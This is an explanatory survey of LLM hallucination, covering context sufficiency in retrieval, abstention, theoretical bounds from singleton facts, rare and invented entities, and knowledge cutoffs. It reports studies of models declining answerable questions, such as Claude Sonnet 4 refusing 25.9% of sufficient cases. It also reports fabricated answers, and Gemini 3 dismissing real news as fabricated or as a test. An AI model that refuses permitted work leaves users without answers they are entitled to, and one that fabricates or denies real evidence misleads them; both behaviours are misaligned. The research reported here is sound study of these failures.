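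Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give an example in a Google blog post, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*. A user asks which laboratory had the "room 404" that gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. One passage explains that a 404 error means a server can't find a page, perhaps because of a typing mistake or a moved file. This passage is highly relevant but doesn't name a laboratory. Another passage is sufficient to answer the question because it says the room was at CERN, the European physics laboratory.

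*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines supplied material as sufficient for a question if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in that material. A plausible answer has to be of the right type, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. Material that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

If the question is which country Ali lives in and the document says "Ali lives in Paris", the context is insufficient, because Ali could live in Paris, Texas. If the document also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context is sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to France. The definition also rules out unsupported steps in reasoning. A document saying that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient to establish where Bob was born unless it also says that all her children were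 born there.

Under this definition, documents are sufficient if they can support an answer, even a wrong one. A passage that tells the room 404 story counts as sufficient, for example, although the story is a popular legend. Joren and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the definition because a working system has to judge its documents without already knowing the correct answer.

### How the researchers tested sufficiency

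Joren and colleagues needed labels for more questions than people could check by hand, so they used a language model. They first labelled 115 combinations of question and context themselves, choosing difficult cases in which the insufficient documents often mentioned the people or places in the question. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example. Its labels matched theirs 93% of the time, with about eight mistakes. Without the example, agreement fell to 87%, and a simple search for the correct answer in the text agreed with their labels 80.9% of the time.

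They applied this labeller to three datasets:

- **FreshQA** has questions whose answers change over time, with links to web pages that should support the answers. The researchers used 452 of them and left out the false-premise questions.
- **Musique** has questions that require combining two to four facts, such as finding a company's founder and then the founder's birthplace. Each comes with 20 text snippets, and the researchers sampled 500 questions.
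- **HotPotQA** has questions based on Wikipedia, some of which need several facts. The researchers sampled 500 and retrieved five passages for each.

The labeller rated the context sufficient for 77.4% of FreshQA questions, about 44% of HotPotQA questions and only 44.6% of Musique questions, even though Musique's creators had supplied the snippets with the questions. A model working only from these documents would have had no sound basis for answering more than half the questions in both HotPotQA and Musique.

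The researchers tested models from 2024, which newer ones have long since replaced. They classified each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination, which they defined as any wrong answer. This table shows the percentage of correct answers, first with sufficient context and then with insufficient context.

| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
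| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

Sufficient documents helped every model on every dataset, but they didn't guarantee a correct answer. Sometimes the model had all the facts and failed to combine them. In other cases the document and the dataset's answer key disagreed, so a model that followed the document was marked wrong.

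### Why documents can reduce abstention

A model with no documents has to answer from its weights, or decline if it lacks the knowledge. Joren and colleagues found that models declined less often when given unhelpful documents than when given none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%.

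Part of this fall is desirable, because some of the documents did contain the answer. But the models also answered when the documents lacked it. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any context makes a model more confident. The prompt may have contributed too. It told the model to answer using only the search results and to end with "The answer is:", and it didn't mention that the model could decline. Like OpenAI's "Only output an integer", this format leaves the model little room to abstain.

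The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The researchers don't name the dataset behind these percentages, and Claude's 52% is hard to reconcile with their accuracy results. If the figures in the table are weighted by each dataset's share of sufficient contexts, Claude with documents answered roughly 51–64% of questions correctly, which leaves at most 49% for abstentions and wrong answers combined.

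Rashtchian and Juan report a more striking change for Gemma, a smaller Google model. It gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. But the second figure covers only the questions whose documents lacked enough information to answer them. These questions may have been harder to begin with, so the documents may not have caused the whole increase.

The 115 hand-labelled cases are more reassuring about abstention. For the 45.2% of them in which people had judged the context insufficient, every model abstained more often than it gave a wrong answer:

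| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

This set has only 52 insufficient cases, so a single answer changes a percentage by almost two points. Even so, wrong answers were 15% to 40% of the responses, when the right response was usually to decline.

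### How models can be right without enough information

Joren and colleagues found that the large models answered correctly in 35–62% of the cases with insufficient context in the three main datasets. They examined these answers and found eight explanations for them.

Luck explains some correct answers given without sufficient context. A guess has an even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and a question about which of two bands has more members is only slightly harder. If a question is ambiguous, the model may happen to choose the reading used in the answer key. The labeller may also mark a sufficient context as insufficient, or the grader may mark a wrong answer as correct.

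In other cases the documents contain part of the answer and the model's weights supply the rest. One HotPotQA-style question is about which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The documents list the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, which the model must have learned in training. For another question, the model must infer that the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Some questions need so many steps, such as comparing lists of race winners year by year, that the labeller rated the context insufficient even though a model could still reach the answer.

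Finally, the model may know the whole answer from training. Joren and colleagues believe this explains most of the 35–62%. But when they removed the questions each model could answer without documents, the models still got many cases with insufficient documents right, so the partial help from the documents matters too.

Insufficient context does not always lead to a wrong answer. A model that reads "Ali lives in Paris" and answers "France" has made an unsupported assumption, but it will probably be right. Joren and colleagues would count this answer as correct if it matched the key.

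The hand-labelled cases had a much lower success rate, between 8% and 23%. The researchers had chosen them to be difficult and dependent on context, so the models could rarely answer from what they had learned in training. The usefulness of a guess therefore depends heavily on the kind of question. An employee's question about a private contract is much closer to the hand-labelled cases than to a Wikipedia quiz.

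### Choosing when to answer

The simplest remedy, having the system decline whenever the labeller finds the context insufficient, would also discard many correct answers. Insufficient cases make up 55.4% of the Musique dataset, and GPT-4o was right on 61.4% of them. The rule would therefore discard about 34 correct answers per 100 questions, while the other 21 or so insufficient cases were wrong answers or abstentions.

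Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence. They used FLAMe, a cheaper labeller than Gemini, to label whether the documents were sufficient. To measure confidence in open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and then asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. This would cost too much with commercial models, so they asked those for their two most likely answers and a probability for each.

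A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns several inputs into a probability, then estimated the risk of a wrong answer:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficient))

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the numbers a, b and c come from fitting the formula to earlier examples. The system answers if the risk is below a chosen threshold and abstains otherwise.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If the system withholds the 30 riskiest answers and 49 of the remaining 70 are right, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 70%. The user receives 19 fewer wrong answers but 11 fewer right ones. A hospital might accept this trade-off, while someone using the model to brainstorm might not, and each can adjust the threshold for withholding answers.

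Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma answered, the method raised the share answered correctly by 2–10%. The largest gain over using confidence alone was more than 10%, for Gemma on HotPotQA when it answered only the safest questions. Gemini gained over 5% on the same dataset when it answered about 70% of the questions. The sufficiency label added nothing for Gemma on Musique, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time and its confidence already identified most of the errors.

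FLAMe's design may have limited these gains. It can process only short texts, so the researchers split the documents into chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted the context as sufficient if any one chunk was. Questions that combine several facts are the most likely to be misjudged, because each chunk will look insufficient if the necessary facts are in different chunks.

### Why fine-tuning did not teach abstention

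A simpler approach would be to train the model itself to decline. Joren and colleagues tried this with Mistral 3 7B, a small open model, using 2,000 training questions from Musique or HotPotQA. In one version, they kept all the correct answers. In another, they replaced the answers to 400 randomly chosen questions with "I don't know". In a third, they did the same for 400 questions whose documents were insufficient, which should have taught the model when to decline.

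| Training | Musique: correct / abstained / wrong | HotPotQA: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None, with documents | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 | 46.6 / 9.2 / 44.2 |
| All correct answers | 31.4 / 0 / 68.6 | 43.4 / 0 / 56.6 |
| "I don't know" for random questions | 23.0 / 1.2 / 75.8 | 41.6 / 0.8 / 57.6 |
| "I don't know" for insufficient context | 23.0 / 2.2 / 74.8 | 41.2 / 2.0 / 56.8 |

Including the "I don't know" examples in training led to slightly more abstentions than training on correct answers alone. But every trained version abstained less and gave more wrong answers than the original model. In slides about the work, Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) call the approach "Not a good solution".

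This experiment is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general. It used one small model and trained only a small number of added weights. The results also varied greatly between saved versions of the model, and the researchers kept the version with the most correct answers. That criterion gives no credit for abstaining when appropriate, so it could have favoured versions that guessed. Training can work when the method differs, since Chen and colleagues taught models to wait for missing information in a conversation, and the vision models learned to decline blank images.

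### Later tests with missing or misleading evidence

Later tests confirm that models often answer without enough evidence, but none repeats Joren and colleagues' full design on newer models. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about models fabricating answers when context is insufficient, but it also used Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it can't show whether newer models behave differently.

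*When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed clinical information from medical questions and offered "insufficient information" as an answer option. GPT-4o abstained in 38.2% of cases, more than any other model tested, while the newer GPT-5 abstained in only 19.2%. GPT-5 had been far better than o3 at declining questions about missing charts, but a missing image and a missing blood test are different problems for a model, even if both make the question unanswerable. The listed answers in multiple-choice questions may also encourage a guess.

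Telling models to abstain when they lack evidence can have a large effect. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gave three models 100 questions without the evidence they were supposed to use. By default, none of the models abstained. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100 questions and GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. A separate program that blocked unsupported answers raised the number of GPT-3.5-turbo refusals to 100.

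This result looks better than it is, because a model that declined every question would have scored perfectly. Any answer also counted as a hallucination, even though the questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that a model can sometimes answer correctly from its weights.

Tests that include answerable questions show how often models decline unnecessarily. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 correctly declined every time the supplied documents contradicted each other, while many models relied on a single document. But it also declined 25.9% of the time when it had enough information to answer, the highest rate of any model tested. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, did so 21.3% of the time, and *LIT-RAGBench* suggests that its weaker reasoning led it to decline questions it could have answered. A model may therefore say "I don't know" because it read the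 documents carefully or because it failed to work out the answer.

Instructions to abstain are less effective when a document contains a false answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages per question and told them to answer or abstain. The researchers created misleading evidence by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. They expected the models to abstain, but the altered passage may well be sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, because it supports a definite answer. A model that follows the passage faithfully will repeat the error. It can detect the error only if something else in the documents contradicts it or the model's weights contain the correct fact.

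## Facts too rare or too recent to be learned

When the prompt contains no useful document, a correct answer has to come from the model's weights. The weights can supply some answers that no training text stated. For example, a model that has learned addition can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls such facts systematic because they follow from rules. An arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, follows from no rule, so a model can learn it only from a text that states it.

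DeepSeek-V3's three wrong guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday are typical of a model that hasn't learned such a fact. All three were real calendar dates in the requested format. The model had learned what a birthday looks like, but that knowledge is no basis for choosing one date over another.

Kalai and colleagues base their theory on an idealised version of this case. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers. The choice is independent of every other question, so learning a million birthdays does not help a model predict the next one.

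### Writing true statements and recognising them

The theory starts with the task of deciding whether a statement, such as "Kalai's birthday is 3 July", is valid, which looks easier than writing one. Kalai and colleagues call this task Is-It-Valid and show that any language model can be used to perform it, by checking whether the model gives the statement a probability above some threshold. A model that rarely writes errors must give most of its probability to valid statements, so this check will usually be right. If no method can separate the valid statements from the errors, the model can't avoid writing errors either.

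To make this exact, they divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an error set E, and write |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. Half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution p, and half are errors drawn at random from E. The check accepts a statement if the model's probability for it, p̂(x), is above 1/|E|. The following bound then holds for any base model, which is a model that has been through pretraining but not post-training:

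err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of test statements that the check misjudges.
- **|V|/|E|** is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** is the model's miscalibration, |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of statements above the threshold. It compares how much probability the model gives to these statements with how much they have in the training distribution.

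The proof splits 2 · err_iiv into the probability of the valid statements that the check rejects and the fraction of all errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the accepted fraction can't exceed the probability that the model writes one of those errors. The rejected valid statements have probability 1 − p(A), which is within δ of the probability that the model writes a statement that the check rejects. Some of that probability comes from errors, and the rest comes from valid statements, which contribute at most |V|/|E| because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. Adding these terms gives 2 · err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the bound.

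If a person's birthday never appeared in training, there is one valid date and 364 wrong ones, ignoring 29 February. A model that treats all dates as equally likely gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the check rejects every date. It classifies the wrong dates correctly but misclassifies the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

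### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

A large δ would make the bound useless, so the argument depends on showing that pretraining keeps it small. Calibration is the agreement between a model's probabilities and what happens. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The theorem requires much less than full calibration, because δ measures miscalibration at only one threshold. Even a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability, and so could not distinguish true statements from false ones, would have a δ of zero.

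Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 80% of the training distribution, but the model gives them only 70% of its probability, so δ is 0.1. Multiplying the model's probabilities for those statements by a number s slightly above 1, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one, would lower the cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the loss at s = 1. If δ isn't zero, changing s can still lower the loss, and a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should make it during training.

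They support this with OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but reinforcement learning, which optimizes a different objective from the cross-entropy loss, made it less calibrated.

### Counting what the training data left out

To estimate an error rate for birthdays, we need to know how often a question will be about a birthday that was absent from training. Nobody can count absent facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is about 20%.

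The estimate works because species that turn up once and species that don't turn up are usually about equally rare. Suppose a species has probability q of being the next one caught. The expected share of N catches that are the only one of their species is the sum of q(1 − q)^(N−1) over all species. The chance that the next catch is a new species is, on average, the sum of q(1 − q)^N. The terms in the two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − q, which is almost 1 for rare species, so the sums are nearly equal.

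Kalai and colleagues define a singleton as a question that appears exactly once in the training data with an answer other than "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. If the questions ask for people's birthdays, a high singleton rate means that many other people's birthdays probably never appeared in the data. The model may still get the birthdays it saw once right, since it may have memorised all of them.

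For arbitrary facts, the following bound holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has, and ln is the natural logarithm. The third term allows for chance variation in the training sample. Suppose that 20% of birthday examples are singletons and each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates. The second term is then 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The result depends heavily on N:

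| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on errors, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | None (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

With 100 million examples, the theorem implies that at least 18% minus δ of the model's responses would be errors. The bound rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples, so it is uninformative at 10,000.

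The theorem also gives an upper bound, which shows that the lower bound can't be raised much. With 100 million examples, there is a perfectly calibrated algorithm that errs at most 20.1% of the time. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), made the same argument with a simple algorithm that memorises the training facts and mixes in random unseen statements at a suitable rate. This algorithm would make a very poor chatbot, but its existence proves that calibration doesn't force an error rate much higher than the lower bound.

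### What the bound assumes

The 20% singleton rate is an illustration, not a measurement of a real training set. The theory assumes error-free training data, so the errors it predicts can't be copied from the data. Real data contain falsehoods, which would probably add to the total. The theory also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in training. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors than the bound suggests.

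The result applies to base models, and a model can avoid it by abstaining. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would equal the share of training questions that had a real answer. It would therefore be badly calibrated, and the bound would no longer apply. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a system that answers what it can from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. They therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Post-training could teach a chatbot to abstain in the same way, although tests that give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing.

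### Testing the prediction

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained models on data whose singleton rate they controlled. They first used IMDb film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often records repeated to produce training sets of 10,000 records with different singleton rates, then trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%.

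An error rate half the singleton rate is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. But some of the errors may come from the simplicity of bigram models, which predict each item from only the previous one and can easily join the start of one true record to the end of another.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on sets of made-up biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and hallucinated less, so the relationship holds beyond bigram models.

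They also tested whether worse calibration would reduce hallucination, as it might if good calibration forces a model to make errors. Late in the smallest T5 model's training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, and hallucination fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but would have kept improving slowly with ordinary training. The two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, hallucinated more after late repetition. Repeating examples early in training reduced their hallucination, but only by 8–10%.

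Repetition is more useful as evidence for the theory than as a remedy. It makes a model more likely to write statements it has learned well, so its freely written text contains fewer falsehoods, but it doesn't teach the model any facts missing from its training. Miao and Kearns also warn that the model may start mentioning the repeated facts where they don't belong.

### How many documents a fact needs

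Researchers can count how often a fact is repeated in a training set gathered from the web, even though they can't control it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched several public training sets for documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, then one of the largest open models, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

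These counts overstate how often the fact itself appeared in the training data. In a sample of 300 documents checked by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. A count of ten documents may therefore include only three or four that stated the answer.

Questions about rare facts might also simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by comparing the models with people who had the relevant text in front of them, and the people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. They then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a set of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had already failed most of them. This experiment is the best evidence that the documents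 cause the difference in accuracy.

Newer studies find the same pattern but show that frequency isn't the whole explanation. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model called nanochat was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in 51 or more training documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five. *LMEnt* (2025) followed models during training and found that they learned some facts that had appeared only one to ten times and forgot others that had appeared more than a thousand times. When a fact first appears in training may also matter.

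Repeating the same documents also has limits. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained existing models further on documents with updated facts. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes through the documents and then collapsed, even though the model kept getting better at predicting the documents' text. Recall improved least for subjects that had been rare in the original training.

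Collecting more web text of the same sort may not help much either, because Kandpal and colleagues found that mostly the same facts are common or rare across separately collected training sets. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a more targeted approach, in which the developers searched for web pages that helped answer factual benchmark questions. In training experiments, adding those pages raised the model's scores. Some improvement was to be expected, since the developers had chosen the pages to match the questions, but the result does show that some of the model's errors came from gaps in its training data that they could fill.

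### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A wrong answer about an obscure subject doesn't prove that the fact was missing from training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts a model had never stored from facts it had stored but couldn't retrieve.

One of their facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appeared, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They chose facts that a reader couldn't guess from the preceding text. To test recall, they removed the article and asked about the fact in both directions (where Oasis first played, and which band first played at the Boardwalk), with two wordings for each. They counted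 a fact as known only if the model was usually right on all four questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but the strongest models failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering immediately. Rarity had a much larger effect on recall than on storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could immediately recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones.

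Letting the models reason before answering helped most with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. Across the models built for such reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but failed to recall, and only 5–20% of those they hadn't stored. Reasoning seems to help a model recall what it learned in training, but it can rarely supply a fact the model never learned.

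These results complicate the older work on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to answer questions about rare facts well. If large models already store most such facts, size may no longer be the main obstacle. However, a fact with its own place in Wikipedia is fairly well documented, even if few people visit the page. A birthday that appeared once in a local obituary is much rarer, and the singleton bound concerns facts that never appeared, so the two findings are compatible.

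### Names that researchers invented

It is hard to prove that a fact was absent from a commercial model's training data, because developers seldom publish those data. Researchers get around this by asking models about invented things, such as a species that doesn't exist. Any specific detail a model gives about that species must be a fabrication.

Bang and colleagues made two sets of invented names for their HalluLens benchmark. For the first, they mixed words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines into new names such as *Penapis lusitanica*. For the second, they had language models invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and searched the web to confirm that none of them existed. They then asked 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, to describe what the names referred to. The table shows how often five of these models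 treated the names as real, and how often those five declined to answer questions about real Wikipedia content.

| Model | Accepted mixed names | Accepted invented businesses, events and products | Declined real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
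| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

Every model did worse on the mixed names, probably because many real species have Latin names and are rarely written about, so an unfamiliar name of this type isn't suspicious. The last column shows that some of the good results came from a general reluctance to answer. Llama 3.1 8B rarely accepted an invented name, but it also declined most questions about real things. Reluctance alone didn't always prevent errors, since Claude 3 Sonnet declined more than half of the questions about real things and still accepted most of the mixed names.

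Newer models still make this mistake, and how often they make it depends heavily on the wording of the question. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, created 62,411 terms and names that don't appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When they asked whether an invented technical term existed, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to reject it 6.3% of the time. When they asked what the term meant, it failed 41.6% of the time, slightly more than the older Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 37.0%. A question about meaning assumes that the term exists, so it works like the false-premise questions about Canada's capital.

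Not all of those answers are equally bad. The invented term "levamisole dermatitis", for example, contains the name of a real drug. A model that explains it as a skin inflammation caused by levamisole has made a sensible inference, but it may still count as hallucinating. Questions about dates leave less room for such inferences, and Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on 14.1% of them. Even when models abstained, they sometimes made false claims about something related. Jung and Gonen found such claims in 17% of the 64 abstentions they checked by hand.

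They also compared the invented terms and names with real ones. The rate at which models declined to answer about invented items correlated strongly with the rate for rare real items (0.78) but only weakly with the rate for common ones (0.31). Invented items are therefore a reasonable stand-in for rare subjects, for which researchers often lack a reliable answer key.

Invented names can cause problems in programming, where a user may ask a model to use a software library that doesn't exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models coding requests that included plausible but fictional names. In 18% of the hallucinations on these requests, the model wrote ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it. Checking the code's imports against a list of published libraries wouldn't catch this, because the code doesn't import anything fictional.

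### Events after the knowledge cutoff

Even a famous event is missing from a model's training data if it happened after the knowledge cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to draft about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They told each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know, and looked for the date when its scores suddenly dropped.

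After that date, the models differed widely in how often they declined to answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% and Grok-4 77%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32%, although its average score for this period was 0.19 out of 2. The smallest Gemma model tested, with 4 billion parameters, declined 13%. All the models had the same gap and the same instruction, so the gap alone doesn't determine whether a model invents an answer.

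Models are also unreliable about their own cutoffs. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021 as its cutoff and OpenAI gives July 2024, but the model's scores dropped in September 2023. For some models, the cutoff is gradual. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that separate stages of training may have covered different periods. Another possible reason is that people have had less time to write about recent events online, so those events appear in fewer documents and, like rare facts, are hard to learn.

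A model may give an outdated answer instead of inventing one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked fine-tuned models about the latest instance of recurring events, such as the most recent Summer Olympics. The models declined 54% of the prompts and hallucinated on only 5%. Outdated answers can be harder to notice than invented ones. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action, it applied older and less protective American limits. That level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, after the model's likely cutoff. The answer included no warning that its information might be out of date.

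### True events that models reject

Models sometimes go further and deny that a recent event happened. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web*. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* recounts that ChatGPT also said people might believe the story because of sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make this mistake, so a training cutoff doesn't always lead to a denial.

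Showing the model evidence doesn't always help. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 would not accept that the year was 2025 when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested it in November 2025. When he showed it news articles and images from that year, it insisted they were fabricated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Its training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. It accepted the date once it could search, as Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes. But search doesn't always solve the problem. In an example from the forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, Gemini had search results about real events of 2025 and concluded that they were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it.

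These denials are hallucinations too, because nothing in the training data or the prompt supports them. They may come from an inference that works well for earlier events. If the United States had captured a foreign president in 2019, thousands of documents in the training data would mention it, so their absence is good evidence that it didn't happen. The inference fails for events after the cutoff, because the training data wouldn't mention them even if they had happened. The model could avoid the error by saying that it has no information about the period.

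Training a model to reject unfamiliar names could therefore improve its results on invented entities but make it worse at accepting new facts. The model's weights can't distinguish the two cases, because neither Storyhouse, the invented bookshop, nor a real bookshop that opened last month appears in the training data.

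## Extending a pattern to cases the training data did not cover

A model can't work out by reasoning whether a bookshop opened last month, but if it has learned addition, it can work out a sum that perhaps nobody has written down, such as 48,213 + 77,906. A model that has learned only what such answers look like may write a different six-digit number instead of the correct answer, 126,119.

### What "beyond the training data" means

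A request can go beyond the training data in several ways. An unfamiliar sum may be new only as a string of characters, because the digits and the method are familiar. A request can also combine familiar things in an unusual way, such as a limerick about tax returns, or be longer than anything in training, such as a sum of two 200-digit numbers. It can also depend on a new rule. If a user defines a ★ b as 2a + b, a model can work out that 3 ★ 4 is 10, but without that definition it can only guess.

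Researchers use the term "out of distribution" for all of these. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, measure the gap between training and test questions by the total variation distance, Δ. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of examples. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If each answer counts as simply right or wrong, their theorem implies that, with high probability,

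test error ≤ training error + 2Δ + a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows

Suppose a tenth of the test questions are of a kind that never occurs in training, and the rest match the training distribution. Then Δ is 0.1, and the gap can add at most 20 percentage points to the error rate. But if a model trains on sums of numbers with up to five digits and the test contains only six-digit numbers, Δ is 1. The theorem then allows an error rate of 200%, so it rules nothing out. A model that had learned addition would still get every sum right. Δ measures only how much the training and test questions overlap, and the same rule can apply to both even when they don't overlap.

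A correct answer to a hard question doesn't prove that a model went beyond its training. The training data of commercial models are seldom public, so outsiders can't calculate Δ or even be sure that a question was new. Developers make mistakes about this too. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026), GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature, and Weil took the post down.

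### When a familiar pattern replaces the question

Kalai and colleagues illustrate distribution shift with the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" Most texts that compare the two materials describe lead as the heavy one. A model that relies on this association may answer "lead", although both weigh one pound. This can happen even if all the training texts are accurate, since lead is denser than feathers.

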